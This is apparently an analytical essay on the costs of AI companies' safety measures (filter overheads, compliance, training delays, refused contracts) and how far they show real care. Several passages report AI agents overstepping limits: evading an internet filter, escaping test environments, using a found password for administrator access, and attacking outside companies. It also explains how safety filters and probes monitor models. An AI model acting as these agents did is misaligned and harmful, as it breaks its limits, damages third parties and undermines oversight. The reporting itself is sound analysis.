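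An opportunistic leader could profit from signing such a contract. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That leaves about 45 cents of each extra dollar of sales, before other expenses. The contract would pay for itself if being trusted brought in another $444 million a year, an increase of less than 0.7%. A company that sells to banks and governments could expect that much from the goodwill even if it didn't care about safety at all, so the $200 million is weak evidence about Anthropic's type. As with the inspection, only the risk of exposure would deter an opportunist.

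### Filters that run on every query

Developers have published better numbers on safety filters than on almost any other burden. A filter, or classifier, is usually a smaller AI model that checks users' requests and the main model's answers, and blocks dangerous exchanges. Its overhead is the extra computing it needs, as a percentage of the computing the main model uses to answer.

Anthropic's first published system had an overhead of 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates such figures by taking 1,000 random exchanges from Claude's public website and calculating how much text each filter would have to read and write. This method is sound for ordinary chat in early 2025, but customers who run long automated tasks may use Claude very differently from the average visitor to the website.

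A year later the overhead had almost disappeared. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the old pair of filters with a combined filter that reads each answer together with the question. It catches more attacks but costs about 50% more. They then added a cheaper filter that screened all traffic and passed only about a tenth of it to the combined one, which, with some engineering improvements, cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Next they replaced the cheaper filter with a probe, a small calculation on signals the main model already produces while it writes, and added another probe to assist the combined filter. These changes cut the cost a further eightfold, so the final system costs less than a fortieth as much as running the combined filter on all traffic. Raising the earlier 23.7% overhead by half and dividing by 40 gives 0.9%, which fits Anthropic's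 estimate of roughly 1% for traffic on its Claude Opus 4.0 model, cited in *Exstill* (2026).

Probes need so little computation because they avoid running a second model, a saving that Google's researchers also describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The formulas in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) show how large the saving is. A separate monitor needs about 2PL operations to read an exchange, where P is the number of adjustable values in the monitor and L is the length of the text in tokens (word fragments). The probe that needs the most computation in the comparison uses 4LH + 5L operations, where H is the number of signals the main model produces for each token. If the text has 1,000 tokens, the monitor has 8 billion adjustable values and the main model produces 5,000 signals per token, the monitor needs 16 trillion operations and the probe needs about 20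 million, roughly 800,000 times fewer.

Both costs still grow with the length and number of conversations, but the probe's is too small to matter. Only a company that runs the main model can read its signals as it works. Anyone else has to feed the finished text through another large model to recreate something similar, which undoes much of the saving. A developer of any size can therefore use the cheap filter if it trains its own model, but a business that rents a model has to rely on the owner's filter.

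OpenAI has reported higher figures. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning, in which one model works through whether another's output breaks the rules, took up to 16% of total computing in some launches. That equals an overhead of up to 19% on the rest of the computing, not far below Anthropic's original 23.7%. OpenAI also saves money by letting small, fast classifiers choose what the reasoning model reviews. More recently, it began monitoring its Astra model for misbehaviour whenever the model uses outside tools, which *Exstill* relays as having a "significant compute cost". The overhead could well rise again as companies sell more agents that act by themselves for hours.

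To compare a filter with the evaluator contract, we need to express the filter's overhead as a share of revenue. Anthropic spends 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, which covers both training and answering customers. If we assume that half of this goes on answering customers, a 1% overhead costs 0.3% of revenue, or about $190 million a year, which is nearly the same as the evaluator contract. The old 23.7% overhead would cost $4.4 billion. The table gives the same burdens for a firm with revenue of $500 million, assuming it spends the same share on computing.

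| Burden | Share of revenue at Anthropic ($67.8 billion a year) | Share of revenue at a smaller firm ($500 million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at $200 million a year | 0.3% | 40% |
| Six evaluators at $3 million a year | 0.004% | 0.6% |
| Filter with 1% overhead | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Filter with 23.7% overhead | 6.5% | 6.5% |

Scale still helps the leader with filters in one way. Inventing, building and testing a cheap filter is a fixed cost, while the savings grow with traffic, so a bigger company gains more. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues had people attack their filter for more than 1,700 hours. But Anthropic published the method, so smaller developers can copy much of it without repeating the research.

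Enforcing its own rules can cost a company far more than filtering. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months. Some of those customers were probably rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to cut them off anyway.

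### What AI laws cost to obey

The best-known cost estimates for the European Union's AI Act date from 2021, when the European Commission proposed it, and concern "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applicants. Legislators had not yet added the duties for general-purpose models, which cover frontier developers. The Commission put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Its consultants listed the tasks the law would create, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied them by the cost of labour.

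The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated a cost of up to €400,000 for a business with a turnover of €10 million. Most of the gap between this and the Commission's lower figure comes from the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures a company uses to check its own work. The Commission's consultants had estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The think tank counted this in full, whereas the Commission's lower figure applies to a company that already has such a system, so both could be right about different companies. The €400,000 is 4% of the smaller firm's turnover and less than 0.001% of Anthropic's.

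California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Before a vote, the legislature estimates a bill's cost to state agencies, which is little help in working out the cost to developers. As a rough estimate, suppose the law requires ten full-time staff at $500,000 each a year. The $5 million total would be 1% of revenue for a firm that takes in $500 million and 0.007% for Anthropic. The leaders' added cost is probably even smaller, because several of them had published safety frameworks before any law required one.

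These sums are modest even for the smaller firm, and far below the 40% in the evaluator example. A critic who says a law will crush small developers should be able to name the duty that would cost them so much. Paperwork probably won't, but compulsory outside evaluation on Anthropic's scale could.

### What companies disclose about safety spending

It would help to know what each company spends on safety in total, as a share of its staff, computing power or revenue. Accounting rules don't require companies to report this, and the few public numbers measure different things. OpenAI's 16% is the top of a range for particular launches, and Anthropic's 1% covers one set of filters on one model's traffic. Even less information seems to be available to outsiders about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

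OpenAI made the most ambitious pledge of a share of its resources in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI never published how much the team had used, so outsiders could not check whether the company was keeping its promise.

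Anthropic's prospectus made much more of its finances public. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and earned over $6.6 million per employee in the preceding year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). But the headcount doesn't show how many of them work on safety, and the company could choose what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and better security protects trade secrets as well as keeping dangerous models from criminals. A firm that wanted to look careful could double its reported safety budget by relabelling such jobs.

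Companies also have reasons to describe the same spending differently to different people, since investors want to hear that caution is cheap and legislators want to hear that it is expensive. thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, whereas Amodei's essays, written for officials and the public, emphasise what the company has given up. The legal risk of misstatement makes the prospectus's figures more trustworthy, but its tone is no more neutral than the essays'.

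Even when companies accurately report the share of computing they devote to safety, the figure can mislead because it measures the computing used, not the protection achieved. Anthropic's filters became harder to defeat while their computing overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1%. Ranking companies by this share would have counted that improvement against Anthropic, and a legal minimum would reward inefficient filters.

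### When cash is not the scarce resource

A defender of the AI companies could object that these percentages understate the sacrifice. Anthropic has $131 billion in the bank, but it can't easily get additional experienced engineers or computing power. If those are what hold it back, a burden that uses them is a bigger sacrifice than the accounts show.

The objection is well supported for computing power. Rijo reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. That was 25 times the yearly cost of the evaluator contract, spent on capacity Anthropic had not booked in advance. When every machine is busy, a filter with a 1% overhead takes up capacity that could have served paying customers. The lost sales could approach 1% of revenue, or $680 million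 a year, compared with the $190 million that would appear in the accounts.

But the same contracts also limit the loss, because a company that can rent more computers at short notice doesn't have to turn customers away. If scarcity doubled the short-term rate from its usual level, replacing the capacity taken by the filter would cost about $380 million, which is still under 0.6% of revenue. The objection is stronger when a company can't get more capacity at any price.

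Staff are harder to replace quickly. In autumn 2026 Anthropic reassigned technical staff to security work. A move like this barely changes the company's accounts, because it pays the same salaries as before, but it loses the work those people would otherwise have done. If 100 engineers on $600,000 a year moved for three months, their pay for that time would be $15 million. At $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee, their absence could cost the company as much as $165 million. That is an upper estimate, since most of the quarter's sales come from models and products built earlier, and the company would have kept most of its customers anyway.

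AI complicates the estimate further. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and the average engineer there now contributes 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Losing an engineer may therefore reduce a project's output more, but colleagues with the same tools may also find it easier to fill in. Some of the work also serves the company's own interests. A company about to list its shares has good reason to protect its models from theft, and even an opportunistic one would move people to security if it thought its defences were weak.

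The scarcity of good engineers also affects smaller companies, and it makes fixed burdens more unequal. If a rule takes up the time of five good engineers, that is about 0.1% of Anthropic's staff. A firm with revenue of $500 million would have around 360 employees if it earned $1.4 million per employee, as Anthropic did a year earlier, so five engineers would be 1.4% of its staff. The smaller firm would also have to compete with Anthropic's salaries to replace them.

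## Setting delays against the lead over rivals

A company with $131 billion in reserve can pay for almost any audit, but it can't recover a month in which its rivals kept working. The harm from a delay therefore depends on the size of the firm's lead. A firm far ahead can easily withstand a delay that could push one with a narrow lead into second place.

### How much caution a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

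Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is how much it minds the rival winning. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader takes precautions s. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Alternatively, it can finish first by keeping its own precautions just below s − D, which is worth almost s − D. It lets the leader win as long as

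s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

This matches the paper, which gives the leader's safety as D/e, capped at 1. The table shows how the follower chooses when D is 0.2 and e is 0.5, so the limit is 0.4.

| Leader's precautions | Value to the follower of letting the leader win | Value to the follower of overtaking | Follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Lets the leader win |
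| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Indifferent |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Overtakes |

Suppose that taking every precaution would delay a model by 15 months and that the leader is three months ahead. D is then 3/15, or 0.2, and the limit of 0.4 allows six months of precautions, twice the lead. The follower could still finish first by spending less than three months on its own precautions, but its AI would then have less than a 20% chance of succeeding. Because the follower values a rival's success at half its own, that is worth no more to it than a 40% chance of the leader's success.

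If e were 1, the limit would be three months, the length of the lead. So in this model a leader never loses the race by delaying for no longer than its lead. If it delays longer, it stays ahead only if the follower finds overtaking too dangerous, and beyond D/e the follower overtakes. The paper assumes that both teams have the same e, but the derivation uses only the follower's, so a follower that is more averse to losing leaves the leader less room for caution.

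Even at the limit in this example, the leader has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. It would take more precautions if it had no rivals. A careful firm with a small lead might not dare to wait longer, so a short delay is poor evidence that a firm cares little about safety.

More competitors also leave the leader less room to delay. Suppose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, every team knows all of them, and e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five, because the average gap between the top two shrinks from a third to a sixth. Surprisingly, the chance with two teams falls to 50% if they know nobody's capability, including their own.

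AI companies know only partly how capable their rivals are, because companies use their best models internally before selling them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of an AI race, therefore assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a lag. A company could then misjudge its lead and delay too long. Leads also change by chance. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), the competitors' knowledge grows partly at random, so the one behind can catch up or overtake. A firm that uses its whole lead for precautions has no margin for bad luck.

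### How rivals respond to a pause

Armstrong and colleagues' leader and follower are equally afraid of a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint about two countries racing towards superintelligence, lets the cost of losing control of AI exceed the value of winning. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* attributes the model to KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and lists its four possible outcomes:

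- In Safe Harmony, both sides pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, both would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up.

Subversion can happen even if both sides think a catastrophe would be equally bad. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion, and each side that races adds ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The leader has an 80% chance of winning if both race and 60% if it alone pauses. Racing gains it an expected $20 billion, so it pauses if a catastrophe would cost it more than $200 billion. The laggard has a 40% chance of winning if it races while the leader pauses, but only 5% if it pauses too. Racing gains it an expected $35 billion, so it pauses only if a catastrophe would cost it more than $350 billion. If a catastrophe would cost each side $250 billion, the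 leader pauses and the laggard races.

If winning were worth twice as much, both thresholds would double, and either side would have to fear catastrophe more before it stopped. The New Indian Express says that in the preprint's model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it gets fewer chips. The columnist uses this to criticise Amodei, who wrote far more in his first essay about restricting China's access to chips than about sharing safety information with Beijing.

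Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn make a more hopeful prediction in a working paper that models firms dividing their resources between speed and safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports their finding that if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. They also find that firms may keep racing even when they expect powerful AI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

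The two predictions assume different reasons for the follower to race. If it races mainly because it fears the leader will get there first, a credible delay lets it slow down. If it thinks it can win, the same delay gives it a chance to catch up. Both kinds of rival could exist, so Anthropic's delay might slow one company and encourage another.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company test a pause by stopping its capability research, moving the staff to alignment and product work, and starting again if nobody followed. This limits how much of its lead the company risks. Irving admits that the company would have to decide whether to resume based on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to act on.

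*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate what a pause by the leader alone might achieve. The chance of global catastrophe is 80% if everyone races, 29% if the leader pauses at the best moment and uses the time for safety work, and 6.7% if both sides pause for 24 months. In a variant in which AI takes longer to develop, the figures are 87%, 49% and 26.1%. In both versions, the leader's pause alone achieves well over half of the reduction in risk that the joint pause does.

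The leader in the simulation can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, even though the follower starts only six months behind. A slower follower can take a year to cover ground that the leader covered in six months. But the modellers fixed the 12 months in advance, so it isn't evidence about how long a real company could wait.

A leader that waits too long may also become less careful itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played rival companies for ten rounds on average, developing their technology either safely or unsafely. Whoever had taken the most steps at the end won. Players who fell behind tended to take more risks. If people in companies react the same way, a careful firm that loses its lead by delaying could become less cautious.

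### How far ahead the leaders are

Critics who say that a front-runner can easily wait are assuming that it has a long lead. Amodei estimates that only a few months usually separate the top American developers and that their advantage over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, the Associated Press reports in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He has a reason to describe the leads as short, because that makes his company's six-week delay look more generous. But in October, Tech Trenches reports, he wrote that Anthropic had probably given up a large part of a "several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model, which is roughly consistent with his later estimate.

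Firms also gain and lose the lead quickly. In his review of Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi says that the company struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, when customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He thinks Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, then put Anthropic back in front, at least until OpenAI's next models. If a firm can lose and regain the lead within a few months, a delay that would use up some of its lead at one time would leave it further behind its rivals at another.

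Estimates of the gap with China vary. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, argues in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI* that China has nearly caught up. He cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March. But thezvi believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly in pushing the frontier further.

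A rival could still take many months to close a gap of 2.7%, depending on how quickly scores rise. Both views could also be right if Chinese developers are good at catching up with existing models but slower to go beyond them. If some of their progress comes from studying or copying American models, a delay at the frontier would slow them too, and the leader's lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), so the gap with China is also a rough guide to how far freely available models trail the frontier.

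Reasonable working figures for the leader's advantage are three months over the nearest American rival and six to 12 months over Chinese developers, although the nearest rival may at times be much closer. None of this evidence suggests that the leader is far enough ahead to wait as long as it likes.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Some coverage wrongly described this as a delay to a finished product. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, called it a pause in releasing the latest model, but Anthropic had not started training the delayed model. Amodei said the company would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by January.

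According to Lotz, he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. He is right if the lead is three months, since six weeks is 46% of that, but it is between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to 12 months. These percentages assume that the finished model arrives a full six weeks late. However, Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report on Amodei's essay, relays his footnote that smaller-scale research continued and would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. The table shows how much difference the recovered time could make.

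| Delay to the finished model | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks (half of the time recovered) | 23% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 weeks (a third recovered) | 31% | 15% | 8% |
| 6 weeks (nothing recovered) | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| 10 weeks (a further month's wait, nothing recovered) | 77% | 38% | 19% |

Another measure of the delay is the progress lost. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single Capabilities Index, on which the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, or about 1.7 points every six weeks. At that rate, a rival would overtake a leader that stood still for six weeks only if it started less than about 1.7 points behind.

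The computing power reserved for the training run was probably useful elsewhere. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on expensive short-term computing contracts. If the machines freed by the delay replaced a fifth of that capacity for six weeks, the company would save nearly $500 million. It could also use them to serve customers or improve existing models. The savings would reduce the financial cost of the delay, but only some uses of the machines would help the next model catch up.

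The staff changes could have the opposite effect. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. That is only about 2% of its workforce, but their absence from their previous teams could slow the next model even after pretraining begins.

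Whether an opportunistic firm would also have delayed depends partly on the purpose of the delay. Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to strengthen safeguards against the theft of its model weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who steals them can run the model without training it. By the end of November, Amodei was giving alignment as a second purpose.

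Preventing theft matters to any leader, careful or not, because a thief could wipe out its lead overnight. Suppose Anthropic would lose a 12-month lead over a Chinese developer if its weights were stolen. A six-week delay would, on average, save as much time as it used if it lowered the chance of such a theft by 12 percentage points, for example from 20% to 8%. If the thief were an American rival three months behind, the chance would have to fall by 46 points, which is hard to believe. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, so its defences evidently had room for improvement.

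An opportunist could therefore have accepted much of this delay to protect its own property. The alignment work is better evidence that Anthropic is careful, but outsiders don't know how many of the six weeks it accounts for. If the security work would have taken five weeks anyway, the alignment work added one week, or about 8% of a three-month lead.

Delays also add up, so two six-week delays would use 92% of a three-month lead unless rivals slowed down too or Anthropic gained ground in between. Amodei also wants to stay in front because he hopes Anthropic's example will pull other companies towards safer practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says setting an example works better for the leading company but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.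 thezvi replies that a company can set an example from second or joint first place. If so, Anthropic could give up more of its lead to be cautious without losing much influence.

### Fourteen days without the newest model

Anthropic's other new restriction is the 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to build more capable successors, though safety, security and alignment research are exempt. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

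Fourteen days is 15% of a three-month lead, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for everyone would be 66% to 99% of it. These figures are upper limits on how much of its lead a firm would lose, because its researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. The firm loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given them.

METR researchers who spent August to October inside Anthropic estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches adds that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that around 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. At the central estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If four new models contributed equally over the year, this gives a rough estimate that each made research about 16% faster.

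Researchers using the older model would then need 14 days for work they could finish in about 12 with the newer one. The wait therefore sets Anthropic back about two days, or 2% of a three-month lead. Using METR's range, the delay is between less than one day and three days. An opportunistic firm would hardly notice such a delay, so the 14-day wait is weak evidence about Anthropic's type.

By the same method, a 90-day wait would set a company back about 12 days for each model, and a 60-day wait about eight. If a new frontier model arrived every three months, a company that waited 90 days each time would almost always be working with the previous generation. It would lose about seven weeks of progress a year, compared with eight days for a company that waited 14 days each time.

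Seven weeks is a little over half of a three-month lead, so a leader might be able to keep up a 90-day wait on its own for a year and stay in front. This weakens the argument that competition rules out waits longer than 14 days. But the estimate assumes that each new model helps only as much as the last few did. If the next one doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set the leader back 45 days, half of its lead, and a 14-day wait would set it back seven. A wait of fixed length sets a leader back further as AI does more of the research, which is also when Amodei thinks a speed limit matters most.

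Anthropic has sometimes restricted internal use for longer than any fixed schedule required. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei says the company delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. A delay like this, which ends when the company has fixed a problem, could protect the public better than a fixed wait. It is also harder to compare with a company's lead over its rivals, because nobody knows in advance how long it will last.

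### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its agents had acted outside their limits. In July the agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause in its latest models' deployment-focused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that prepares them for customers. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

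The second pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

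No law required either pause, so both were self-imposed burdens. But an incident makes it riskier for any firm to carry on. Suppose a pause costs $200 million and would prevent a possible $1 billion accident. If an opportunistic firm puts the chance of an accident at 5%, it expects to lose $50 million by carrying on, so it keeps training. After its own agents have attacked another company, it may raise its estimate to 30%. Its expected loss is then $300 million, and it pauses for the same reason a careful firm would. A decision to stop after a serious incident is therefore weaker evidence of a firm's type than a decision to stop before one.

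Amodei says that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay. If that is accurate, the delay is better evidence of care than OpenAI's pauses. However, Anthropic had its own incidents that summer. According to NDTV, it disclosed in its prospectus that four models had escaped their test environments and accessed real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Like OpenAI's pauses, these steps are weaker evidence of care because they followed incidents.

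KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that Google and Meta also reported that their models had hacked outside companies during tests. So by the time Anthropic announced its delay, every leading developer had reason to expect trouble from customers and officials if it ignored security. The delay could be a response to that pressure even if no incident at Anthropic directly caused it.

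How long a firm waits after an incident can be more informative than whether it pauses. An opportunistic firm has reason to resume once the danger to its business has passed, while a careful one may wait until it has fixed the underlying problem. OpenAI's two-week pause in August would use up 15% of a three-month lead if it delayed the next model by the full two weeks, about a third of the share for Anthropic's pretraining delay. The September pause had no fixed end date, and OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

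## Refused customers, withheld models and what the firm gets back

A company that turns away a customer or withholds a model gives up sales, but other customers may trust it more, researchers may prefer to work there, investors may consider it less risky and politicians may treat it more favourably. The net cost of its restraint is the profit it gives up minus the value of these benefits.

Suppose a developer refuses a customer who would have paid $300 million a year. If the developer keeps 45 cents of each extra dollar after paying for computing, as Anthropic roughly does, the refusal costs it $135 million. News of the refusal then attracts other customers who pay $200 million, of which the developer keeps $90 million, and makes good researchers easier to hire, which saves another $15 million. The net cost is $30 million. An opportunistic firm would keep the original customer, but a careful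 firm would refuse if it valued preventing the customer's project at more than $30 million. If the news instead attracted $300 million of new business, the developer would get back $150 million, including the hiring savings, which is more than the refusal cost. Any firm would then refuse, so observers couldn't tell from the refusal whether the firm was careful or opportunistic.

Only the return a firm expected when it decided can have influenced its choice, so a refusal that unexpectedly turned out to be profitable may still have been a real sacrifice. Even an expected profit doesn't prove that the firm was insincere, because a careful firm collects the same rewards as an opportunistic one.

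Amodei has published the longest list of such sacrifices, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (新智元, 2026) summarises Calvin's nine complaints against Anthropic, which included $500 billion of computing deals, a secret chip-design team and quiet changes to its safety commitments. Calvin argued that if OpenAI had done the same things, Anthropic's staff would have called it proof of greed. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer, among them turning away companies under Chinese control. Both lists could be accurate, but Amodei's covers only the costs, so an outsider has to work out the returns separately. Refusing Chinese-controlled customers, for example, may have kept them from using Claude's answers to train competing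 models, and it pleases many politicians in Washington.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by mid-2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) treat this delay as a credible signal in *Decoding Intentions*, the CSET report that applies the four kinds of costly signal to AI. They say that by waiting until another company released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off. They class the lost revenue as an instalment cost. They are less impressed by OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's tests and known dangers.

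The delay turned out to be expensive for Anthropic, which lost its chance to be first when ChatGPT made OpenAI a household name. But few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to become a mass product, and even OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview. If Anthropic thought it was giving up a few million dollars of early sales, its decision is weaker evidence of care than the eventual loss suggests.

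The CSET report also says that Anthropic wanted to promote industry norms and wasn't trying to recover the lost revenue through a larger market share. This asserts the motive that the delay was supposed to reveal, and other motives could also explain the delay. Anthropic was a young company that had raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021, according to Dubach. It had reason to keep its small staff on research, and a reputation for restraint would help it recruit people who were uneasy about OpenAI. Some people who dealt with its leaders in those years came to believe that it would sell only second-best models and leave others to push the frontier. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its rivals' models. Either Anthropic had changed or these people had mistaken one decision for a lasting policy.

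Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time. The New York Times saw an email in which Sam Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded her for the report, which he thought criticised OpenAI's safety efforts and praised Anthropic's. He considered the report dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the report as an academic analysis of how the public can judge the intentions of those developing AI. Altman tried to push her off the board. A few weeks later the board dismissed him, but he soon returned and she left.

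The quarrel is evidence that a firm can gain something from restraint. Altman evidently believed that an academic report could damage OpenAI by making a competitor look more careful. If a reputation for care was valuable to OpenAI in 2023, it was valuable to Anthropic too, so the net cost of holding Claude back was smaller than the lost sales.

### The Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions because it feared that the military might use the model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk.

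Anthropic could have replaced the $200 million contract fairly easily, with about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. The blacklisting was a larger threat because it also stops military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic told a court in March that the blacklisting could cost it billions of dollars in sales that year. To replace $2 billion, it would need more than 8 million new subscribers.

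Anthropic did gain some users from the refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart within days of the dispute becoming public. But most people who download the app use it for free, and nobody outside the company can tell how many later paid. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so the refusal didn't cripple the business. Demand for AI was rising quickly anyway, though, so that growth doesn't measure the return on the refusal.

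Hegseth had threatened the designation before Anthropic gave its final answer, so the company knew roughly what it was risking. It could hardly have counted on an app-store surge to make up for the damage, which makes the refusal better evidence than a gesture with an obvious reward. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic thought the threat was a bluff, expected the courts to overturn the designation, or feared that its own researchers would resign if it gave in. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours but said its contract contained similar limits, so the two companies' choices don't clearly show that one was careful and the other opportunistic.

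The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different rule, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using it. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

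The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with noble intentions, but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on what the company does, not why. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a company that builds restrictions into its model might also stop the model from doing work the department had paid for. An estimate of the refusal's net cost to Anthropic therefore has to include both the trust it gained among some customers and the trust it lost with its largest potential government customer.

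The refusal also concerns only some of the dangers people worry about. It is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up money to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it gives a legislator much less evidence about whether the company would slow the development of more capable models.

### Claude Mythos and the pause on releases

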